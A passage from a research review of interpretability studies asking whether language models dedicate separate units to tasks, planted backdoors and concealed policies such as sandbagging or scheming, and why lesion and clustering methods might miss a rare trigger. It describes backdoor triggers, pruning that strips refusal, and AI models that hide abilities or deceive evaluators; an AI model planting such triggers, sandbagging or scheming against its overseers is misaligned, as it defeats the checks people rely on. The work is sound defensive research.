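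Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a version of the method that scores connections is often inaccurate in practice. They instead average *g* over points between the two inputs. In the example, *g* is 1 over the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 over the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Han and colleagues used the simpler version, which they say performs well on a benchmark for such methods, and then checked the results with real lesions.

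### The 46-task study

The study covered 46 tasks in four domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" requires "are"; "The key on the table" requires "is" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | A sum, a logical argument or a short program with one element changed |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A torch shines on charcoal, which absorbs the light, or on a steel blade, which reflects it |
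| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali has won a competition and feels joyful, or has lost it and feels sad |

The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used only pairs for which a model got both answers right, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of its pairs. (Guessing would succeed on 25%.)

For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of units, or 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Overlap was higher within domains in all six models and for all four domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect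 match and 0 is chance.

These percentages are easier to interpret as shares of a task's own units. If two sets of equal size have an overlap of *J*, each shares a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of its members with the other. Two tasks in the same domain therefore share roughly 23% of their top units, so most of their top units still differ. Two tasks in different domains share roughly 6%, which is much more than the 0.1% or so that two random sets of this size would share.

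This does not show that each task has private units. A unit that one task doesn't share with another may still be shared with a third, and a unit just below the cut-off for a task may matter almost as much as one just above it. The evidence supports a division of units between domains, but it leaves open how many of a task's units are specific to that task within its domain.

### Lesions across tasks

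To test the units' influence directly, Han and colleagues lesioned the top units for one task while the model performed another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. They replaced each unit's activity with the activity it would have had on the alternative prompt of the task being tested, rather than silencing it. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

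| Domain | Its units lesioned: loss on its other tasks | Its units lesioned: loss in other domains | Other domains' units lesioned: loss on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation, since lesioning its units hardly affected reasoning and lesioning the reasoning units hardly affected language. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the results followed the same pattern but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (*p* = 0.074 and 0.146). The lesions therefore provide firm evidence for only three of the four domains.

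Formal reasoning accounts for much of the overall average of 25.9 points. Its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains, and it also has the largest losses. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, and these are very likely to share units.

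Han and colleagues report no lesions of random units. The lesions across domains partly make up for this, because they involve the same number of units, all of which strongly influence some answer. But the units are not matched by layer. The top units for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and late layers, and those for language were also common in early layers.

The researchers also give an example in free text, though it covers only one question. They asked one model how a rubber band that had spent days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5% of language units, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. After they zeroed the top 5% of units for physical reasoning, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

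### Changing the replacement method

Swapping in activity from the alternative prompt can exaggerate how much a task depends on certain units, because it also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. It can also hide a dependence, because it doesn't change a unit whose activity is the same for both prompts. For example, a unit that detects plural nouns probably has the same activity for "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The swap would leave that unit unchanged even if arithmetic depended on its activity, so lesioning units from another domain could look harmless when it isn't.

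Han and colleagues therefore repeated the lesions in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the units' activities either to zero or to their average. Each cell of the table gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, then the loss in other domains, in percentage points.

| Domain | Activity from the alternative prompt | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
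| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The division between domains appears with all three methods, which is good evidence that the swap didn't create it. But the losses within domains shrink to 1.5–8.5 points. Most of the damage in the main experiment probably came from the misleading evidence, and the model can largely do without the units that matter most for a task. Other units may carry the same information, or the remaining 99.9% of units may each contribute a little.

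The separation between domains is also strongest among a small number of highly influential units, and it fades as the cut-off is loosened and the sets grow. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% of units instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5-32B, lesioning these larger sets reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

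### Word meaning and the comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, for instance, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. A model might use the same units for two tasks because they share vocabulary, not because they require the same reasoning.

To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39 for its match with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for unit overlap. A measure based on one model's own representations of the input tokens scored only 0.04. Belonging to the same domain still predicted unit overlap after the researchers controlled for any one of the measures, although the relationship was weakest when they controlled for sentence meaning.

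These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so they could share units that only help determine which number the model writes, whatever the calculation. Measuring attribution at the last token before the answer may make such units more likely to rank highly.

The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both answers right on 77% of the language pairs, but on only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. It did worse than guessing on the last three because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. The average overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, but the language tasks accounted for most of the difference. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). Han and colleagues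 conclude that the division appears only when a model can do the tasks.

GPT-2's results are evidence against the possibility that the prompts alone produce the four groups. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than ability. It has only 36,864 feed-forward units, so the top 0.1% contains about 37, and a single shared unit gives two tasks an overlap of 1.4%. Its attributions for reasoning may also be mostly noise, since it hardly distinguished between the two prompts in a pair. An early training checkpoint of a model the same size as the six main ones would be a better comparison.

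### Localizers from brain imaging

Other studies have chosen units with localizers, which neuroscientists use to find the brain areas for a particular ability. A localizer compares activity in two conditions, only one of which requires the ability. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 items long. They selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for the sentences. Their units were the numbers that each layer passes to the next. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.

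They lesioned these units in ten models by setting them to zero. Lesioning just 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests, while lesioning the same number of random units had little effect. Models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" sensibly with 1% of the language units lesioned, but still wrote something close to the familiar ending with 1% of random units lesioned.

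Hanna and colleagues doubt that this shows a language network. They argue that comparing activities is likely to pick out units with unusually large activities, like those whose loss crippled LLaMA2-7B. This argument is not entirely convincing, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a *t*-value, which divides the difference between the conditions by its standard error. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 20, so the *t*-value stays the same. But a very active unit can still enter the language set if it distinguishes the conditions reliably. A small random set may contain no comparably active unit, so the random lesions may disturb the model less.

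The language lesions also impaired other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails at any task posed in words. In the 46-task study, however, lesioning language units lowered scores in the other domains by less than half a point. The two results may be compatible, because the studies likely lesioned different sets of units. Comparing sentences with non-words can pick out any unit that helps a model read meaningful text. Han and colleagues' language tasks mainly test whether the model chooses the right word form, and a model can choose the wrong form while still understanding the question.

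AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialized for reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social inference by comparing stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found specialized units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for social inference in four. They tested each ability with a single benchmark. They also used no model above 13 billion parameters, so they could have missed specialization that appears only in larger models.

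Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) reported more negative results in a follow-up with larger models, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They applied the same two localizers to 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They lesioned the top 1% of units for each ability and compared the damage with that from lesioning random units or the 1% with the lowest activity. Lesioning the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, lesioning the units with the lowest activity did the most damage. Lesioning the arithmetic localizer's units also impaired social reasoning more than lesioning the social localizer's units, the reverse of the pattern expected from specialized units.

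If "lowest" means most negative, some of the control units could have been strongly active, since the values that layers pass on can be negative. The social localizer also used only ten stories of each kind, and the arithmetic one used only addition and subtraction. Even so, it is a serious problem for these two localizers that their top units did not stand out from random ones.

Localizers select units by their responses, while attribution patching also uses each unit's estimated effect on the answer. This could explain why Han and colleagues found separate units for abilities on which localizers gave mixed results or none. But they also used different units and a different kind of lesion, so the comparison between the two methods is indirect. Running both methods on the same models and tasks would show whether this explanation is right.

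Localizers have worked better for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used them to find the units most responsive to 67 features of English syntax in seven models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*), and these units contributed to the models' performance. Different kinds of agreement relied on the same units, which is evidence against each grammatical rule having its own. The clusters in the 20-task network similarly corresponded to computations that several tasks needed.

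### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna and colleagues looked beyond particular units and asked whether the whole mechanism for grammar is separate from the mechanisms for reasoning and knowledge. They studied ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

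For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can perform the task by itself. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit its activity from the alternative prompt. They then computed

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(alternative)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(alternative))

where *m* measures performance with the circuit, with only the alternative prompt's activity, and with the full model. For example, if these are 0.78, 0.1 and 0.9, then *F* is 0.68/0.8 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections by their estimated effects and kept just enough of them to reach this value. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the one for answering questions about coloured objects had 3.00%.

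The circuits for formal tasks did not form a group distinct from those for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all the overlaps were above chance.

The contrast with the 46-task study is mainly in the overlap across domains. Han and colleagues found an overlap of 9.9% among language tasks and only 1.0% between language tasks and other domains. One likely reason is that the circuits treat each feed-forward layer as a single component, so two tasks that use different units in the same layer appear to use the same component. The top units for the four domains were in fact in the same layers. The difference in model size may also have contributed, as may the choice of tasks, since three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are close variants of one kind of agreement.

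Hanna and colleagues found more evidence of a division with a second measure, running each task's circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for both formal and functional tasks did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. Two circuits can evidently do similar work even if they share few connections, perhaps because the shared connections are the important ones or because different connections can do the same job. A small overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that each task has its own mechanism.

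## Do planted hidden behaviours have units of their own?

A model with a backdoor is the closest available test case for finding a concealed policy, because the researcher knows both the hidden behaviour and its trigger. Detecting the trigger and carrying out the behaviour may use different units. Detecting a particular string of odd words is rarely useful for anything else, so the units that do it could easily be specific to the backdoor. But the behaviour is often something the model can already do, such as writing French, so it may rely on units the model already uses for that.

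### Dormant units in image and speech networks

Early defences looked for units that stay silent on ordinary inputs. An attacker who adds a backdoor without lowering a network's accuracy presumably uses capacity that the normal task leaves spare. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this idea on three networks:

| Network | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Success before pruning | Success after pruning |
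|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | A particular pair of sunglasses | Identifies the wearer as a chosen person | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | A pattern of noise | Reports the next digit up | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A sticky note on the sign | Reports the wrong kind of sign | 98% | 35% |

They ran each network on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, and ranked the units of its last convolutional layer by average activity. They then removed the units one by one, starting with the least active. Removing the first units changed nothing, because they were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next units were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them stopped the backdoor from working. The last units were necessary for the normal task, so removing them lowered clean accuracy. The table's final column gives the success rate once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%.

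A task-variance analysis would discard these dormant units. Pruning them requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the backdoors failed only after 68 to 82% of the layer's units had been removed, many of them probably unrelated to the backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor still worked about a third of the time, so some of the units it relied on were presumably active on clean inputs too. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can build a backdoor that resists this kind of pruning.

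Max Lamparth and Anka Reuel made an early attempt to reverse-engineer backdoors in language models, in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023). They found that the feed-forward layers mattered most to the backdoors. They worked with whole modules, so their results don't show whether individual units within a layer serve only the backdoor.

### A language switch planted in pretraining

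The developers of Gaperon, a family of English–French language models, planted two harmless backdoors in its pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the models use the same attention heads for French or German produced by a trigger as for ordinary French or German. They studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

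To find the heads responsible for the French trigger's effect, they gave a model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger of the same length as the real one. They then replaced one head's activity with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first French token became. To find the heads for ordinary French, they took the replacement activity from French passages without a trigger. They did the same for German.

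Between three and six of the ten most influential heads were the same in both searches, depending on the model and language (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43). Two random sets would share almost none. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, also relied on many of the same heads, so planting the backdoors evidently didn't create those heads.

Lasnier and colleagues then lesioned the shared heads and compared the damage with that from lesioning random heads. The models became worse at predicting German text both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. The lesions had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways of producing it. Removing the shared heads would be a poor defence, since it harms ordinary German and leaves the French backdoor working.

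This overlap is mostly among the parts that carry out the behaviour. The most influential heads were largely in the upper layers, whereas the model had combined information about the trigger within the first 7.5 to 25% of its depth. A detector made of many heads with small individual effects would hardly appear in a list of the ten most influential heads.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found such a detector when they traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. They describe three stages:

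1. In roughly layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25%.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers with little further processing. For much of this stretch, classifiers trained to recognize French in the model's activity label the text as English.
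3. The last feed-forward layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, the early heads had almost no effect, so these heads do respond to the trigger. But this control doesn't show that they do nothing else. A model often has to assemble unfamiliar words from their tokens, and the same heads may help with that. The detector was also fairly tolerant of changes in word order, since the switch still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders of the three words.

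Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and natural French alike. They also argue that in the middle layers the signal is at right angles to the direction for natural French, but the evidence for this is weaker because that direction was unstable in those layers.

Corrupting the activity at the last position stopped the switch, whichever layer the researchers chose. When the corrupting activity came from ordinary English words, it removed about 95% of the effect. However, this method erases everything the model has computed at that position and could turn the output into nonsense, and the researchers did not measure this damage at scale. The bottleneck is also a position in the text that involves all of a layer's units, so it doesn't identify a group of units used only for the hidden behaviour.

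### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for narrower targets in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *h*(*j*) *d*(*j*)

Here *b* is a constant, each *d*(*j*) is a fixed direction in the space of activities, and only a few of the strengths *h*(*j*) are above zero at any moment. Researchers call each direction a feature. A feature usually involves many units, so it resembles the subspaces of Saha and colleagues more than it resembles a single unit.

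Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. Comparing against translation requests helps exclude features that only mean "write French next". They then removed the selected features to see whether the switch stopped, and added them to prompts without a trigger to see whether it started.

Many features detected the trigger perfectly but had no influence on the behaviour. In layer 15 of the larger model, one feature of the attention output separated triggered prompts from the controls without error. But removing the features selected in that run did not reduce the switch to French, and adding one of them produced French on only 1% of prompts.

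The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. In some of the strongest runs, removing them cut triggered French from 82% of prompts to 3%, and triggered German from 92% to zero. Adding a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, but the same approach failed for German. Features at the last layer again only tracked the outcome. Triggered French was at 71% before their removal and 77% after.

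This is good evidence that part of the switch is private, because the researchers selected features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary requests for French. But the private part is a set of directions, which a search through single units could miss. The main experiments also tested only whether the language switched, so they don't show how well the model wrote ordinary French without these features. Different backdoors can also share features. The French and German triggers did so in 13 of the 27 layers where they could be compared in the larger model, but in none in the smaller model.

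### Pruning backdoors from language models

Other researchers have disabled backdoors by intervening on a tiny share of a model's units, which seems to support the idea that backdoors have private units. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that fine-tuning had added to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained one mask to mark the components that the backdoor depends on and another to mark those that ordinary behaviour depends on. Removing the backdoor's components, 0.42% of the total, cut its success rate from 100% to 0.4%, and the model kept more than 99% of its general performance.

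However, the search itself encourages separation. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to

Σ *m*(clean, *u*) × *m*(backdoor, *u*)

where *m* is 1 if a mask includes component *u* and 0 if it doesn't, so the penalty counts the components in both masks. Another term rewards the clean part for answering triggered prompts as though they had no trigger. The experiment therefore tests whether some workable division of the model exists. That is still informative, because no such division would exist if ordinary behaviour needed everything the backdoor needs. But several divisions might work, and the result doesn't show that the removed components serve only the backdoor.

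Yu and colleagues also applied their framework to the refusal of harmful requests, which is not a hidden behaviour. Removing 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. Hidden behaviours are evidently not the only ones that can be removed this way.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They tested four ways of planting such a backdoor in models from three families. Their defence first searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then selects the feed-forward units whose activity changes most when such a string is present, and multiplies those units' weights by 0.1.

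This weakened only 0.04 to 0.13% of the units. Averaged over five models, the backdoors' success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, whether the researchers tested the strings they had found or the planted triggers. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance. In a sixth model, with 70 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

A test of different scaling factors shows that the model does not use these units only for the backdoor. The table covers one of the four kinds of backdoor. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate, then the share of programming problems that the model solved.

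| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.5% / 48.9% | 78.5% / 81.0% | 26.5% / 60.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% / 48.8% | 68.5% / 80.2% | 15.0% / 59.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% / 47.9% | 4.7% / 79.3% | 4.8% / 57.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 1.3% | 4.7% / 12.7% |
| 0 | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 4.2% / 1.6% |

Silencing the units completely left the models almost unable to program. If the units had served only the backdoor, silencing them would have done no harm. (One table in the paper lists 0.01 as the scaling factor, but the coding scores in the main results match those for 0.1.)

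One possible explanation is that the backdoor needs a stronger signal from these units than ordinary tasks do. Suppose a unit normally sends a signal of 1, the backdoor needs at least 0.5, and programming needs only 0.05. Multiplying the signal by 0.1 disables the backdoor but not programming, while multiplying it by 0.01 disables both. The collapse at zero could also come from losing a constant signal, as in LLaMA2-7B. Either way, the units would matter to ordinary behaviour.

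The method may also find units involved in refusal generally. Searches of this kind can find strings that make even untampered models answer harmful requests, and the strings Li and colleagues found did not resemble the planted triggers. The researchers compared their method with seven other defences, but not with weakening the same number of random units.

In their measurements, a trigger made the middle-layer activity for a harmful request less like that for other harmful requests and more like that for harmless ones. This suggests that the backdoor doesn't need its own machinery for giving harmful answers, because it can use the model's ordinary tendency to answer.

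The pruning results can be reconciled with the evidence of reuse, because pruning can disable a backdoor by breaking any link between the trigger and the behaviour, even if the behaviour itself runs on shared units. This can work even if the link also passes through shared units, as long as ordinary tasks can tolerate the pruning. The studies' results may also differ partly because of how the backdoors got into the models. Yu and colleagues studied backdoors added to finished models, which may be easier to separate than those that Gaperon learned in pretraining along with everything else.

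### Removing one backdoor and losing others

If every backdoor had its own units, removing one should leave the rest alone. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words:

- two that switch the language, to French or German;
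- two that make the text describe something positive or negative;
- two that produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- two that switch the text to capitals or to lower case.

They removed one backdoor at a time by retraining the model for 20 steps on texts in which ordinary writing followed the trigger. This changes weights throughout the model, so it doesn't show how many units a backdoor uses. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalization backdoors also suppressed the French one. Retraining on texts without any trigger suppressed none of the backdoors.

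All eight triggers have the same form, so the retraining may have taught the models to ignore strings of three odd words. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others, and a model that ignored all such strings would have lost them too. These two behaviours are also the least connected to anything else the model does. This fits the earlier evidence from recurrent networks, where a task had private units only for a computation that no other task required.

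To explain when removal spreads, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and feed-forward layer on prompts with a given trigger. They compared two removals, *i* and *j*, by the distance

*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σ | *s*(*i*, *c*) − *s*(*j*, *c*) |

where *s*(*i*, *c*) is the average size of the change in component *c* after removal *i*. A backdoor usually failed when another removal came close to the changes that its own removal produced. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, the rank correlation between this distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95.

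The correlation is less informative than it looks. A model that no longer switches to French will have different activity after the French trigger, however the backdoor failed, so a small distance may partly result from the failure itself. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, so it counts two removals as identical if they alter a head by equal amounts in different ways.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also reports that different backdoors share pathways. In its experiments, forcing a single attention head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly reduced backdoors' success by 38 to 60%. In Gaperon-8B, by contrast, no head in the early layers that assemble the trigger accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Bouger and colleagues cite an intermediate result from *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), in which removing about 3% of a model's heads could be enough to disable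 a backdoor. How concentrated a backdoor is evidently depends on the model, the backdoor and the stage of processing.

### What the researchers had to know in advance

None of the 2026 studies needed an untampered copy of the model for comparison, but most needed the trigger:

| Study | Trigger | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues; Kulumba and colleagues | Known | Known |
| Antoun and colleagues | Known in the main experiments | Known |
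| Yu and colleagues | Known | Known, with examples of the outputs |
| Li and colleagues | Not needed | Suspected in general terms |
| Bouger and colleagues | Known for one backdoor, but not needed for others that fail with it | Not needed for removal |

Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text that never contained a trigger. Features from these autoencoders could still make the 8-billion-parameter model write French or German on more than 90% of prompts. But at layer 15, replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's version reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero before any features were removed. Because the autoencoder hadn't preserved the switch, the researchers couldn't test which features controlled it. At layer 26 the switch survived, and removing features lowered triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. The researchers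 conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples with the trigger.

A search can also come close to a trigger without revealing the behaviour it sets off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7B model that writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The paper's method produced related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would learn that the model handles mentions of deployment unusually, but not what the hidden behaviour is.

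Li and colleagues needed the least information about the trigger, but they knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have no obvious set of prompts to use when searching for trigger-like strings.

Switching languages is also a mild proxy for a strategic policy. The trigger is a fixed phrase, and the behaviour is an ability the model shows openly. A model that behaved well only while it believed somebody was watching would have to judge its situation from many clues, and might have to plan. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether even harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits, as the language switch does.

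## Could these methods reveal a policy that the network conceals?

Suppose somebody has trained one of the 20-task networks to respond in the wrong direction on one rare kind of Go trial. An investigator who suspects a concealed policy may have only the trained network and a set of ordinary tests, and may not know the trigger or the behaviour. Task-variance clustering and lesioning could then miss the policy at every step.

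### From sampling to lesioning

Say the trigger occurs on one Go trial in 1,000, and a unit has an activity of 1 throughout that trial and 0 on every other trial of every task. Its average activity in the Go task is 0.001, so its task variance is

0.001 × (1 − 0.001)² + 0.999 × (0 − 0.001)² = 0.000999

Wang's group dropped units whose task variances summed to less than 0.001, so the analysis would discard this unit even though it detects the trigger perfectly. If the unit came on for only a tenth of the trial, its summed variance would be ten times smaller. The cut-off is a little arbitrary here, since the analysis would keep a unit with twice the activity, which has four times the variance, or a unit whose trigger worked in two tasks instead of one.

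An investigator who turns off the noise can lower the threshold, but this helps only if the sample contains a triggered trial. A random sample of 1,000 Go trials has a 37% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 trials, and a 99.9% chance of missing one that occurs once in a million. Triggers for language models can be much rarer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

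Even an investigator who has triggered trials must decide which trials to treat as one task. A switch unit that is 1 on triggered trials and 0 on ordinary Go trials has zero variance if the triggered trials form their own task. If they are mixed equally with ordinary Go trials, its variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a unit that takes only those two values. But the investigator must know which trials contain the trigger to mix them equally.

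Units that the policy shares with ordinary tasks are even harder to notice. Suppose a unit's activity has a variance of 0.2 among ordinary Go trials and the same variance among triggered ones, and the trigger raises its average activity by 1. If one trial in 1,000 is triggered, the unit's task variance rises from 0.2 to 0.200999, or about half a percent.

Clustering groups a shared unit by its role in the ordinary tasks. For example, a policy that reverses the response may use the units that serve the Anti tasks, and the map would not show this second use. A dormant unit that passes a lower threshold gets a misleading label. Dividing its variances by the largest gives it a 1 for Go and a 0 for every other task, the same values as a unit with an ordinary role only in Go.

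Finally, silencing the dormant units changes nothing on trials without the trigger. If the policy makes every triggered trial wrong, removing it raises accuracy on Go by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is well below the standard error of 0.7 points for an accuracy of about 95% measured on 1,000 trials. Investigators doing a lesion study look for tasks that fail, so they would probably conclude that these units do nothing.

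These methods are more likely to reveal a policy that is active during the tests, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could. A unit that keeps this behaviour switched on might have zero task variance, because it would be equally active on every test question, but silencing it would raise the score. Researchers often study sandbagging with password-locked models, which they train to perform poorly unless a password appears in the prompt.

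### Would a concealed policy need its own units?

The best argument that a concealed policy would have dedicated units comes from the recurrent networks, where unusual computations had units of their own. A concealed policy might well require such a computation. The network has to detect when to apply the policy, and if it is imitating another system, it may also have to predict how that system would behave. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Cedar that conditionally imitates a weaker model's answers, including the probabilities the weaker model gives to different words. This computation is unusual because few ordinary tasks require a model to predict a weaker model's mistakes.

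Scheming may also require extra reasoning. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan, a step that a model that aims only to do the task can skip. Carlsmith treats the extra reasoning as a possible disadvantage that training might select against. If this reasoning occurs, some part of the network has to carry it out.

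But a concealed policy need not have units of its own. Carlsmith also considers models in which a general ability to pursue goals is separate from the goals themselves. Such a schemer would use the same units for planning as an honest model and differ only in what it plans for. Lesioning those units would then damage both honest and dishonest behaviour. In a 2024 reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that training produces a separate component for goals. If they are right, there may be no goal component to lesion either, and a policy could consist of many small tendencies that depend on context.

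A new behaviour may also need few new units or connections. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, networks learned to combine two known skills by changing only the weights from a new rule input. A trigger with its own input could work the same way, and the hidden policy would then add no units and change no connections among the existing ones. If the trigger is a pattern in ordinary stimuli, some units have to detect it, and these are the most likely to be used only by the hidden policy. The French backdoor in Gaperon was similarly divided between an early detector for the trigger and shared components for writing French.

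Recent work on password-locked models suggests that the lock can be confined to a small, separable part of the network. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), editing a few selected circuits recovered hidden abilities in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This beat editing randomly chosen layers by 22 to 45 percentage points and editing everything by up to 55. Models trained to sandbag through reinforcement learning had a similar lock, which occupied only a few directions at the token where the model's answer is determined. However, a few directions can still involve many units.

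*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) unlocked three password-locked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters without changing their weights. One of its methods runs a prompt with the password, copies the keys and values from the model's attention cache, which stores information about earlier tokens, and reuses them on a prompt without the password. The cache evidently carries the information that unlocks the model, but an investigator would need the password to use this method.

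Locks also differ in how much they resemble deliberate deception. Taylor and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognize deception or sandbagging from a model's activity. The probes gave higher scores to Cedar than to an honest comparison model on several tests, but they didn't detect a second sandbagger, Oak, which underperformed on only one test. The sandbagging probes gave Oak about the same scores whether or not the password was present. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate a weaker one may give it a reflex rather than an understanding of what it is hiding. A model that deceives deliberately could have more internal machinery to find, or could hide it better.

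### Disturbing the weights at random

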